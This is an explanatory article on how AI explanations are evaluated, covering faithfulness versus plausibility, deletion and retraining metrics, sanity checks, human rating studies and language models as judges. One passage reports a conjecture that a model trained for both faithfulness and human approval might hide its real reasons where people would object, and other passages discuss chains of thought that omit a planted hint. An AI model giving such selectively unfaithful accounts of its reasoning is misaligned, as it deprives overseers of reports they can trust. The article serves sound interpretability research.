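# Evaluating AI explanations and eliciting a model's implicit predictions

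## What an AI explanation is, and why its quality is hard to measure

An explanation of an AI system is a statement, in words, scores or diagrams, of why the system behaved as it did. People want explanations because they cannot read the systems directly. A programmer who writes a tax calculator can point to the line of code that produced a figure, but nobody writes the rules of a large neural network. Training sets billions of numbers inside the network, and its behaviour depends on their combined effect. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) and the neighbouring field of interpretability build methods that produce explanations. Judging whether those explanations are good is a separate and less settled problem.

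### From text to answer, and the kinds of explanation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses arithmetic to mix in information from other tokens and produce a new list for each token, called an activation. The numbers that govern this arithmetic are the model's weights, or parameters. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

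After the last layer, the network produces output probabilities, one number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. For a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes predicting the next token as the primary training objective of these systems. A classifier has fewer possible answers. In an example from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), a model given the film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." assigns the label "positive" a probability of 0.7. Researchers often call this number the model's confidence.

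The simplest explanations attach a score to each feature of the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes such an explanation as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of token i to the prediction. We can get these scores by deleting tokens one at a time and measuring how much the output changes, or by computing gradients, the rate at which the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. But scores for single tokens don't capture relationships between tokens. In Sun's fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence, and the match between the two occurrences supports the verdict.

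A self-explanation is one that the model itself writes, in ordinary sentences. It may be a justification written after the answer, or a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before answering. A justification written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer, but a chain of thought can, because the model reads it back in before answering.

Other explanations describe the inside of the network. A researcher may find a unit that becomes active on passages about contract law and label it accordingly. Researchers also label the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features. In other methods, a language model takes an activation as input and writes a sentence about what the activation contains. That sentence describes a list of numbers at one layer and does not directly state why the model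 gave its answer, although it reads like a self-explanation.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose a clinic uses a model to rank patients by urgency. For an 81-year-old man with chest pain, the model outputs "urgent", then gives his age as the reason. The nurse finds this explanation sensible. A technician then reruns the case with the age changed to 50, and to 30, and the output stays the same. When she changes the postcode, it drops to "routine". She repeats the exercise on two hundred patients and finds that only changing the postcode changes the output.

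The explanation was plausible, meaning that it convinced the people who read it, but it was not faithful, because it did not match what actually produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing these two properties and that this was dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination in that case. In the clinic, for example, somebody would have checked sooner if the model's explanation had been gibberish.

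Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this distinction that a test of faithfulness must not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. If people understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation, they would not need one, so their ratings measure plausibility. Comparing an explanation with the reasons a human expert would give doesn't test faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should look wrong.

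Better decisions by users are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

A surprising explanation is no easier to interpret. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a picture, the viewer cannot tell whether the model relied on that part or the explanation method misidentified what the model relied on. The nurse would have had the same difficulty if the explanation had named the postcode.

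Jacovi and Goldberg also called for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so for some inputs it will not match what the model does. A critic can always find such an input and declare the method unfaithful, and by 2020 many papers had done this. It is more useful to ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to rely on.

### Obstacles to measuring faithfulness

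The technician's job was easy because the model had a few named inputs and she could change each one. Usually the true cause is hidden, even when anyone can download the network's weights. A researcher can then log every multiplication, but the log is an enormous table of numbers, and no entry gives a reason such as "because of the postcode". Outsiders also lack the weights for many leading systems, as Ku and colleagues note. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) states that chain of thought has no gold metric without a ground truth for the model's underlying reasoning, and that every existing metric is a proxy.

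Proxies can disagree badly. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of judging whether a chain of thought acknowledged a hint planted in the question. All three were applied to the same 10,276 cases, in which twelve open-weight models had switched their answer to match the hint. A set of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, and adding a panel of three language models raised that to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to judge whether the hint had served as a reason, gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by the second method and seventh by the third.

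Most of the disagreement was over what counts as an acknowledgement. For sycophancy hints, in which an authority such as a professor suggests the wrong answer, the patterns-plus-panel method counted 883 cases as faithful that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet counted two as faithful that the other method rejected. The chains of thought mentioned the hint, but the methods differed on whether a mention was enough. A proxy can also rank models in the wrong order. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), one proposed metric, based on how much the answer shifts when the chain of thought is removed, clearly separated two models but scored the more faithful one lower.

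A second difficulty is that one behaviour can have several true explanations. Asked why birds can fly, one person may describe lift and another may describe feathers, muscles and bones. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses this example to introduce the levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

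The levels apply to language models too. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 (2023) counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Their explanation is that 30 is presumably more common in ordinary text, and a system built to predict text does better on probable outputs. This may well be right, and it can be stated without identifying any part of the network. Someone who traced the units involved in the miscounting would have a different explanation, and both could be true. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that do clock arithmetic with different-looking circuits but share one abstract algorithm. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and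 purposes, because making a crude adjustment to a model and guaranteeing its performance call for different amounts of detail.

Explanations at different levels can coexist, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found explanations at the same level that contradict each other and still pass the tests. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different sub-networks reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single sub-network could be read as several different series of logic gates. Two different algorithms also got perfect scores on a causal test, in which the researcher overwrites an internal state and checks that the output changes as the algorithm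 predicts. A perfect score on these tests therefore does not identify a single explanation. Exhaustive search is only possible in very small networks, so the experiment cannot show how many rival explanations a large model allows. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict or control a model may be good enough.

Another problem is that editing an input to test an explanation can make the input unrealistic. Deleting "great" from the film review to see whether it mattered leaves "The acting is", which real reviewers do not write. If the model's confidence falls, the missing word may be the reason, or the model may be reacting to a kind of text it never saw in training. Hsia and colleagues call such inputs "out-of-support". The usual fix is to retrain the model on texts with words removed, but they are unconvinced by it because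 the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. Similarly, changing an 81-year-old's age to 30 without changing his medical history may produce a record of a patient who could not exist.

Finally, a score may stop measuring what it did once somebody optimises for it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Hsia and colleagues demonstrated this with a score called comprehensiveness, which is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence after the highlighted words are removed. If confidence in "positive" falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the score is 0.3. A higher score is supposed to mean that the highlights caught what mattered. The researchers wrapped a classifier in a second program that detects whether words have been removed from a text. The program passes whole texts to the original classifier but sets the confidence to zero for texts without their highlighted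 words, which raises the score in this example to 0.7.

On film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for one highlighting method, while predictions and explanations on whole reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than that of every honest method in the comparison. This proves that the score can rise without the explanations getting better. The cheating was deliberate, however, so it is still an open question whether ordinary training would have the same effect.

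In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on one faithfulness metric also improves its scores on others. They took three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, sampled several chains of thought per question, scored them on one metric and trained the model towards the highest scorer. Four of their metrics damage or rewrite the chain of thought and measure the effect on the answer. Training on one of these four improved another of the four in 45 of 72 comparisons on one question set and 51 of 72 on a second, which is only moderately better than chance. Gains carried over more often from a different type of metric, which removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. Training on it improved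 the other metrics in 24 of 30 comparisons and 23 of 25. The metrics therefore overlap in what they measure, but none can replace the others.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) raises a worse possibility, so far only a conjecture, that a model trained for both faithfulness and human approval might learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would object to its real reasons.

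### Three levels of evaluation

Most researchers classify their tests of explanations by the three levels in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The levels differ in how much they involve people and how closely the test resembles the task the explanation is for.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing the real task. In the clinic, nurses would triage patients with and without the model's explanations, and the researchers would count the errors they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Such studies give the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful, but they are slow and require experts' time, which is expensive.

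Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Laypeople might choose the better of two explanations, or read a patient's record with the explanation and guess the model's output, a measure known as simulatability. They might also say which detail of the record would have to change for the output to change. In functionally-grounded evaluation, a program computes a formal quantity without human participants, such as the length of the explanation or the fall in confidence after a deletion. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but someone has to show that the quantity reflects something people care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels to inform one another, so that findings from real tasks would guide the choice of simplified tasks and formal quantities.

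This scheme conflicts slightly with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, under which the nurses' improved triage would not be evidence of faithfulness. The conflict mostly disappears once we specify the question being asked. A clinic manager deciding whether to show explanations to staff needs to know whether they improve triage. An auditor looking for discrimination by postcode needs a faithful explanation, and a study showing that nurses were satisfied and accurate would not help her.

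### Many metrics and no agreed target

Dembinsky and colleagues set out to collect every measure of explanation quality that needs no human participants. They reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. These contained more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers merged into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly target faithfulness, which the reviewers call fidelity. Others measure such things as how short an explanation is or whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Twenty-five groups suit explanations that score input features. The reviewers found only two that had been used on natural-language explanations, though they thought fifteen more could be adapted. They also note that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so a developer may not know whether 0.3 is good.

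In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) see this abundance as a sign that the field built methods before deciding what they were for. They argue that it still lacks an agreed definition of an explanation. They used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These percentages are rough, since the team agreed with 88% of the 25 answers it checked by hand.

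They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty, and 23.5% had either skipped the question of whether explanations were faithful or assumed the answer. Most still found the tools helpful. The sample is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

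One reply to their argument is that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with theory trailing behind, and explainability might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could always measure whether predictions improved, while explainability has no equivalent measure of success. This seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests that explanation methods need goals that can be checked. They cite counterfactual explanations as a good example because the goal is exact, which is to find the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. Anyone can check whether a proposed change alters it. They criticize methods that promise to be useful to someone, and they exempt work on model internals whose goal is scientific understanding.

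### Implicit predictions

A system that explains nothing still has expectations, in the limited sense that its internal states or outputs favour some continuations over others. This implies nothing about experience. For example, a language model given the words "The glass rolled off the table and" will put more probability on "shattered" than on "sang", even though nobody asked it for a forecast. Ku and colleagues point out that predicting the next token accurately requires implicit inferences about the events the words describe. An implicit prediction is what a system expects, as shown by its internals or reactions rather than by a stated forecast.

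Researchers can elicit a model's implicit prediction in two ways. A readout translates activations into something a person can read, without changing the model, and may show what answer the network was heading towards several layers before it produced one. A situational probe compares the model's reactions to constructed situations, usually matched pairs, without examining its activations. Suppose a clinic has a language model that drafts triage notes. A researcher could give it two notes that are identical except for the postcode, each cut off before the verdict, and check whether the probability of "urgent" changes. The model would not have to explain anything. For models that predict video, researchers use surprise, the gap between what the model predicted and what it was then shown.

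Asking the model directly is simpler, but its answers may be inconsistent. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4's stated probabilities for an event happening and not happening systematically failed to add up to 1. Other work they review started from GPT-4's predictions about how long things last or how far they extend, and worked backwards to the unstated assumptions that would produce them.

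Implicit predictions avoid part of the first obstacle, because researchers can record the output probability directly. The probability is still easy to misinterpret, since a model may give a word low probability because the event is unlikely or because the word is rare. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words, although the cipher worked the same way in both cases. Matched pairs guard against this confusion by keeping the wording as constant as possible and varying only the fact under test.

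## Asking people to judge explanations

Evaluators who test explanations on people usually set one of three tasks. In the clinic, they could ask nurses to rate the model's explanation, to read the explanation and guess the model's output, or to triage the patient themselves after seeing both. An explanation that does well on one task may do badly on another.

### Rating scales

In a rating study, participants read an explanation, usually after using the system, and mark how far they agree with statements about it. The researcher adds up or averages the marks. A standard instrument is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). It has eight statements, each with five possible answers from "I disagree strongly" to "I agree strongly". With the name of the system filled in, they include:

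- "From the explanation, I understand how the tool works."
- "This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail."
- "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the tool."

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They separate it from the "goodness" of an explanation, which other researchers judge in advance with a yes/no checklist. They hypothesize that good and satisfying explanations give users an accurate picture of the system, which leads to better performance and the right amount of trust. A high satisfaction rating is direct evidence only that users feel they understand the system, so a separate test is needed to check whether their picture of it is accurate.

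The evidence for the scale is mixed. At a meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people judged which statements were essential, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped one that many found confusing. Answers to the remaining statements were consistent with one another. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. The good explanations scored much higher on average, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The reported average for good explanations, 42.75, also exceeds the published scale's maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version or scoring method.

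According to one of the bad explanations, computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up past hurricanes that began in the same place and choosing their most frequent path. This is coherent but wrong, and a reader who knew nothing about forecasting would have little reason to mark it down. Users of an AI system also often know too little to tell that an explanation is wrong.

Asking people more questions about each explanation may not help much. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios for feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust and other qualities. Most of these ratings correlated with each other and with overall satisfaction. The better explanations may have been better in every respect, or participants may have formed one general impression and repeated it in each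 rating.

### Placebo explanations

If ratings tracked understanding, explanations with no useful content would get low ratings. Researchers test this with placebo (or "placebic") explanations, which sound like explanations but add no information. The idea comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people accept less informative excuses when the inconvenience is small.

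Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, recruited 189 people online and divided them into three equal groups. Participants had to choose the age at which each of several fictional people should claim US Social Security retirement benefits to collect the most money over their lifetime. They knew each person's age, lifespan, marital status and basic benefit.

Everyone practised on ten cases and, after each answer, saw the best ages to file. One group got no explanation. Another got placebo explanations, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third got useful ones, for example that this person will live a long time and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then answered ten more cases without help and earned bonuses for accuracy.

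| Explanations during practice | Average error on the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

The useful explanations led to statistically significantly lower error and larger bonuses than the placebos, which were no better than no explanation. Compared with no explanation, the useful explanations led to significantly larger bonuses, but the difference in error was not significant.

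Participants nevertheless gave the AI agent similar satisfaction ratings whether its explanations were useful or empty. The averages were equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale, although this result was only just significant (p = 0.048). Two of the three statements behind the rating were about enjoying the agent, so the rating may have measured how pleasant the agent was. For two other ratings, satisfaction with the practice round and the explanations' perceived power, the researchers could establish neither a difference nor equivalence. Only one of the three measures therefore supports the claim that empty and useful explanations are equally satisfying. It is safer to conclude that the test detected a difference that the ratings did not.

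Ratings also depended on how well people had done. Participants with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice round and rated the explanations as more powerful. A developer who collects ratings after an easy session may get higher scores without improving the explanations. Shymanski and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after it was tested.

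Their study is narrower than its title suggests. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and the "agent" used a pension calculator whose rules they knew. The test measured how well people had learned those rules, so it couldn't show whether an explanation of an opaque model was faithful. Experts might also be better than laypeople at spotting an empty explanation.

### Predicting the model and making decisions

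A prediction task measures simulatability. Participants see an input and an explanation and guess the model's output, and their score is the share of outputs they guess correctly. If people with the explanation do better than people without it, the explanation carries information about the model's behaviour. Some researchers also change the input and ask for a new prediction, so that participants can't as easily read the answer off the explanation.

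In a decision task, participants see the model's recommendation and explanation, then answer the question themselves. Their score is the share of correct answers. Researchers can compare it with the scores of people who had no AI and people who saw only the recommendation. This shows whether the explanation helps people answer correctly, which includes noticing when the model is wrong.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran both tasks on the same 24 photographs of food. The question was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the plates. It explained some answers by showing four plates it classed as similar, and others by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

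In the prediction task, 183 participants were told the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. They trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, and 62% preferred that version.

In the decision task, preferences reversed. Of the 65 people who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and they also trusted that version more. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar plates. People making decisions preferred the explanations that left them more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, and the accuracy scores from the prediction task did not reveal this.

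On average, people were still more accurate with explanations. Their accuracy was 74% with the recommendation and an explanation, 68% with the recommendation alone and 46% with no AI. The two baseline groups were small, with 19 and 18 people. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

They suspect that the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can make a decision by accepting the AI's recommendation without reading the explanation. They also asked 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. This account is plausible, but the online experiments also differed in other ways. For example, only the people predicting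 the AI's answer knew the true fat content. The "real" decision was also a ten-minute paid exercise that had no consequences for anyone's diet.

### Matching the test to the use

Evaluators cannot run a decision study for every new method. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (HCOMP 2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues accepted the criticism of prediction tasks but argued that a simplified test can still work if it measures what a particular use requires. Someone making decisions with an AI needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, which a prediction task does not measure. A better simplified test might ask participants to judge from the explanation whether the model's answer is uncertain.

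In a survey, 35 XAI experts and 32 online workers with investing experience rated the importance of 12 criteria for different uses of explanations, on a five-point scale. For auditing a model, they rated faithfulness clearly highest (4.66). For decision support, they gave similar ratings to conveying the model's uncertainty (4.31), being open about the explanation's own limits (4.24), faithfulness (4.22) and being easy to understand (4.07). For learning what a system can do, they rated ease of understanding slightly above faithfulness and were willing to give up some detail to get it.

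Experts and users sometimes wanted different things. Users rated tailoring explanations to their needs and preferences at 3.88 on average, while experts rated it at 3.14. A researcher who relied on colleagues' opinions could easily leave this criterion out.

The survey has the weakness that Buçinca and colleagues identified, because people reported what they thought would help them in imagined situations. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that people's actual behaviour may differ. Their results can help an evaluator decide what to measure, but someone still has to check whether explanations with high scores lead to better decisions.

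### Language models as judges

Researchers also have language models rate explanations, which is faster and cheaper than using people. The prompt contains the explanation, some context and the rating questions, and the model returns scores. To check these scores, researchers have people rate some of the same explanations and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree.

*XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to produce 17,252 sets of ratings for explanations from five methods, applied to models trained on tables of data. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation for eight qualities, including clarity and faithfulness, while playing the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. For comparison, 48 people rated six explanations from a single case about whether a telecoms customer would leave. The correlation between human and model ratings was 0.693,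 where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This agreement is fairly strong, but because it comes from one case, it gives only limited support for trusting the other ratings.

Earlier results were less encouraging. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, a small Mistral model and 38 people judged explanations, produced by two methods, of a model that identified iris flowers. They rated five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues and predicted the species. All three kinds of judge gave lower ratings when there was no explanation. But GPT-4o rated the two methods differently on all five statements, while the human ratings did not differ significantly on any. The researchers ran each language model 38 times to match the number of people, but repeated runs of one model are not independent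 opinions.

In the prediction task, explanations made people significantly more accurate but made no significant difference to GPT-4o, so its accuracy could not be used to tell which explanations would help a person. GPT-4o may not have needed the explanations, because the prompt included the flower's measurements and the averages for both species. Wang and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready to replace human judges.

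Agreement can be weaker still in specialist fields. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on passages selected to explain predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. Most of the better results reached only "fair" agreement, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even these scores were unreliable because the study used only 30 documents.

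The choice of agreement measure matters too, because two judges can have similar overall agreement with humans but differ greatly in how often humans confirm their positive judgments. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), language models judged whether a chain of thought acknowledged that a hint had influenced the answer. Human annotators agreed with gpt-oss-20b in 80% of cases and with GPT-4o in 87%. But when the judge reported an acknowledgement, they agreed with gpt-oss-20b only 36% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

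Researchers can also test a judge by planting faults. *C2-Faith* (2026) took verified chains of reasoning and either replaced a step with one that did not follow or deleted steps. The judges were much worse at locating a bad step than at detecting that there was one, and they consistently overrated the completeness of chains with missing steps. This method tests whether judges notice faults visible in the text, not whether they can tell if the written steps produced the model's answer.

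### Why a text-only judge cannot establish faithfulness

Two clinics could use different models, one that ranks patients by age and one that ranks them by postcode. Both models might label the same 81-year-old "urgent" and give his age as the reason. A judge that sees only the patient's record, the output and the explanation would receive the same text from both clinics. It would have no basis for scoring the two explanations differently, although only one is faithful. A more capable judge or a human expert would have the same problem.

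The judge can still catch some bad explanations, such as one that cites a detail missing from the record. Beyond that, it can only estimate how plausible the explanation is. Human raters who saw the same text have the same limitation, so the judge's agreement with them does not solve the problem.

Telling the judge to ignore persuasiveness does not solve the problem either. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) told a language model to score faithfulness and not reward a persuasive story, but its prompt awarded up to four of the ten points for describing a plausible internal reason. In one example, the model under study answered "No" when asked, in a counterfactual situation, whether the capital of Chad was named Canberra. The judge considered an explanation based on real-world geography unfaithful because it ignored the counterfactual. But the judge could not tell whether the model had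 ignored the counterfactual too, in which case it would also have answered "No" and the explanation would have been correct.

*XAI-Arena* provides some evidence that such scores can disagree with a test on the model itself. Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings with a test that removes the features an explanation calls important and measures how much the output changes. The correlation was −0.127, so explanations that did better on the removal test did not tend to get higher ratings. The ratings depended heavily on which method had produced the explanation, and the prompt named the method, so GPT-5.4 may have been scoring the method's reputation. Removal tests also have problems, including the unrealistic inputs they create, so the low correlation does not prove that the ratings were wrong. But a removal test does run the model again, which is the only way to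 distinguish the two clinics without looking inside their models.

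## Removing what the explanation calls important

If a word drove a model's decision, deleting it should change the decision, and keeping only that word should roughly preserve the decision. The same goes for a part inside the network. Most automatic tests of faithfulness rest on these two expectations. They are harder to apply than they look because a network cannot run with a part missing. Whoever removes something has to replace it, and the result depends on the replacement.

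### Deleting words from the input

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined comprehensiveness together with a companion score, sufficiency. If p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, then:

- comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)
- sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for a film review. The probability falls to 0.40 when we delete the words the explanation highlights, and to 0.85 when we keep only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.50, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone should be enough to keep the probability from falling much.

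Neither score means much without the length of the highlight. Someone who highlights the whole review gets a perfect sufficiency of 0 and has explained nothing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore limited each method to the number of words that human annotators typically highlighted. In another version, they deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the falls in probability. They also scored randomly chosen words for comparison. Their results for film reviews were:

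| Source of the highlights | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how much information it takes from each token. They agreed best with the words people chose, but LIME did better on both deletion scores, even though it matched people's choices little better than chance. This fits the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. LIME may have had an advantage, though, because its method resembles the deletion test. It runs the model on many copies of the text with words removed and fits a simple formula to the outputs.

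Redundancy causes a different problem. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful" and either alone would be enough for the model's prediction, deleting "great" doesn't change that prediction. An explanation that names only "great" then gets a comprehensiveness score near 0, even though the model used the word.

Deletion scores are also open to cheating. The wrapper program that Hsia and colleagues used on film reviews also worked on articles about clinical trials. It raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the best score without cheating was 0.16. Accuracy on whole articles did not change.

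Researchers still use deletion to choose between explanation methods for newer models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposed tracing a prompt's influence through the intermediate text a model writes. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters, this method beat a simpler version in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The comparisons assume that removing an important input makes the original output less likely, so the problems described here apply to them too.

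### Inputs the model never saw

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far a model's accuracy can fall just because its inputs are unfamiliar. Their image classifier correctly classified 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network of the same kind on pictures damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the damaged pictures were unlike any it had been trained on.

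Their solution was to retrain the model every time, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace a share of the top-ranked pixels, say half, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, then repeat for other shares.

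The faster accuracy falls, the better the ranking. By this standard, three basic methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine the rankings from 15 noisy copies of each picture, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the four informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

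Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the original one, but argued that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample. Each picture has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the correct label is the colour of the first pixel. One model uses the first pixel and another wrongly uses the second. A faithful method would select a different pixel for each model. A method that always selects the first pixel provides no information about either model, but it gets a better ROAR score than the faithful method because deleting that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label. ROAR measures how much information the removed pixels contain about the correct label, whether or not the model used them.

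The same thing happens with real pictures. Song and colleagues blurred the heatmaps from several methods before running ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant of the test. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the deleted region. A classifier of bird species was right 71% of the time when retrained on pictures with a random half of the pixels missing, but 28% of the time when the missing half was one solid rectangle. Blurred heatmaps produce solid patches, which reduce accuracy more wherever they fall.

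Another approach is to prepare the model for deletions in advance by training it on texts with gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model was trained on that type of change. Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the model that people use. But it cannot be applied to a finished model that was trained without such gaps.

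### Scrambling the model

Another check, which takes less compute, removes what the model has learned and leaves the input alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. After each step they made a new heatmap for the same picture. A heatmap that explains what the model learned should change a lot.

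Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that uses the last layers of an image network, both passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing gradients, produced nearly the same heatmap for a scrambled network as for a trained one. Its heatmaps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird in one picture stayed visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was soon unrelated to the original, which someone judging by eye could easily miss.

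In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels. If a method gives the same heatmap for this network and for one trained on the true labels, it can't explain any link between pictures and labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

These checks can rule out a method but cannot show that it is faithful, since a program that drew a new random heatmap every time would pass both. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites Yona and Greenfeld (2021) as showing that the results also depend on the data. A pass or fail on one set of pictures may therefore not carry over to another.

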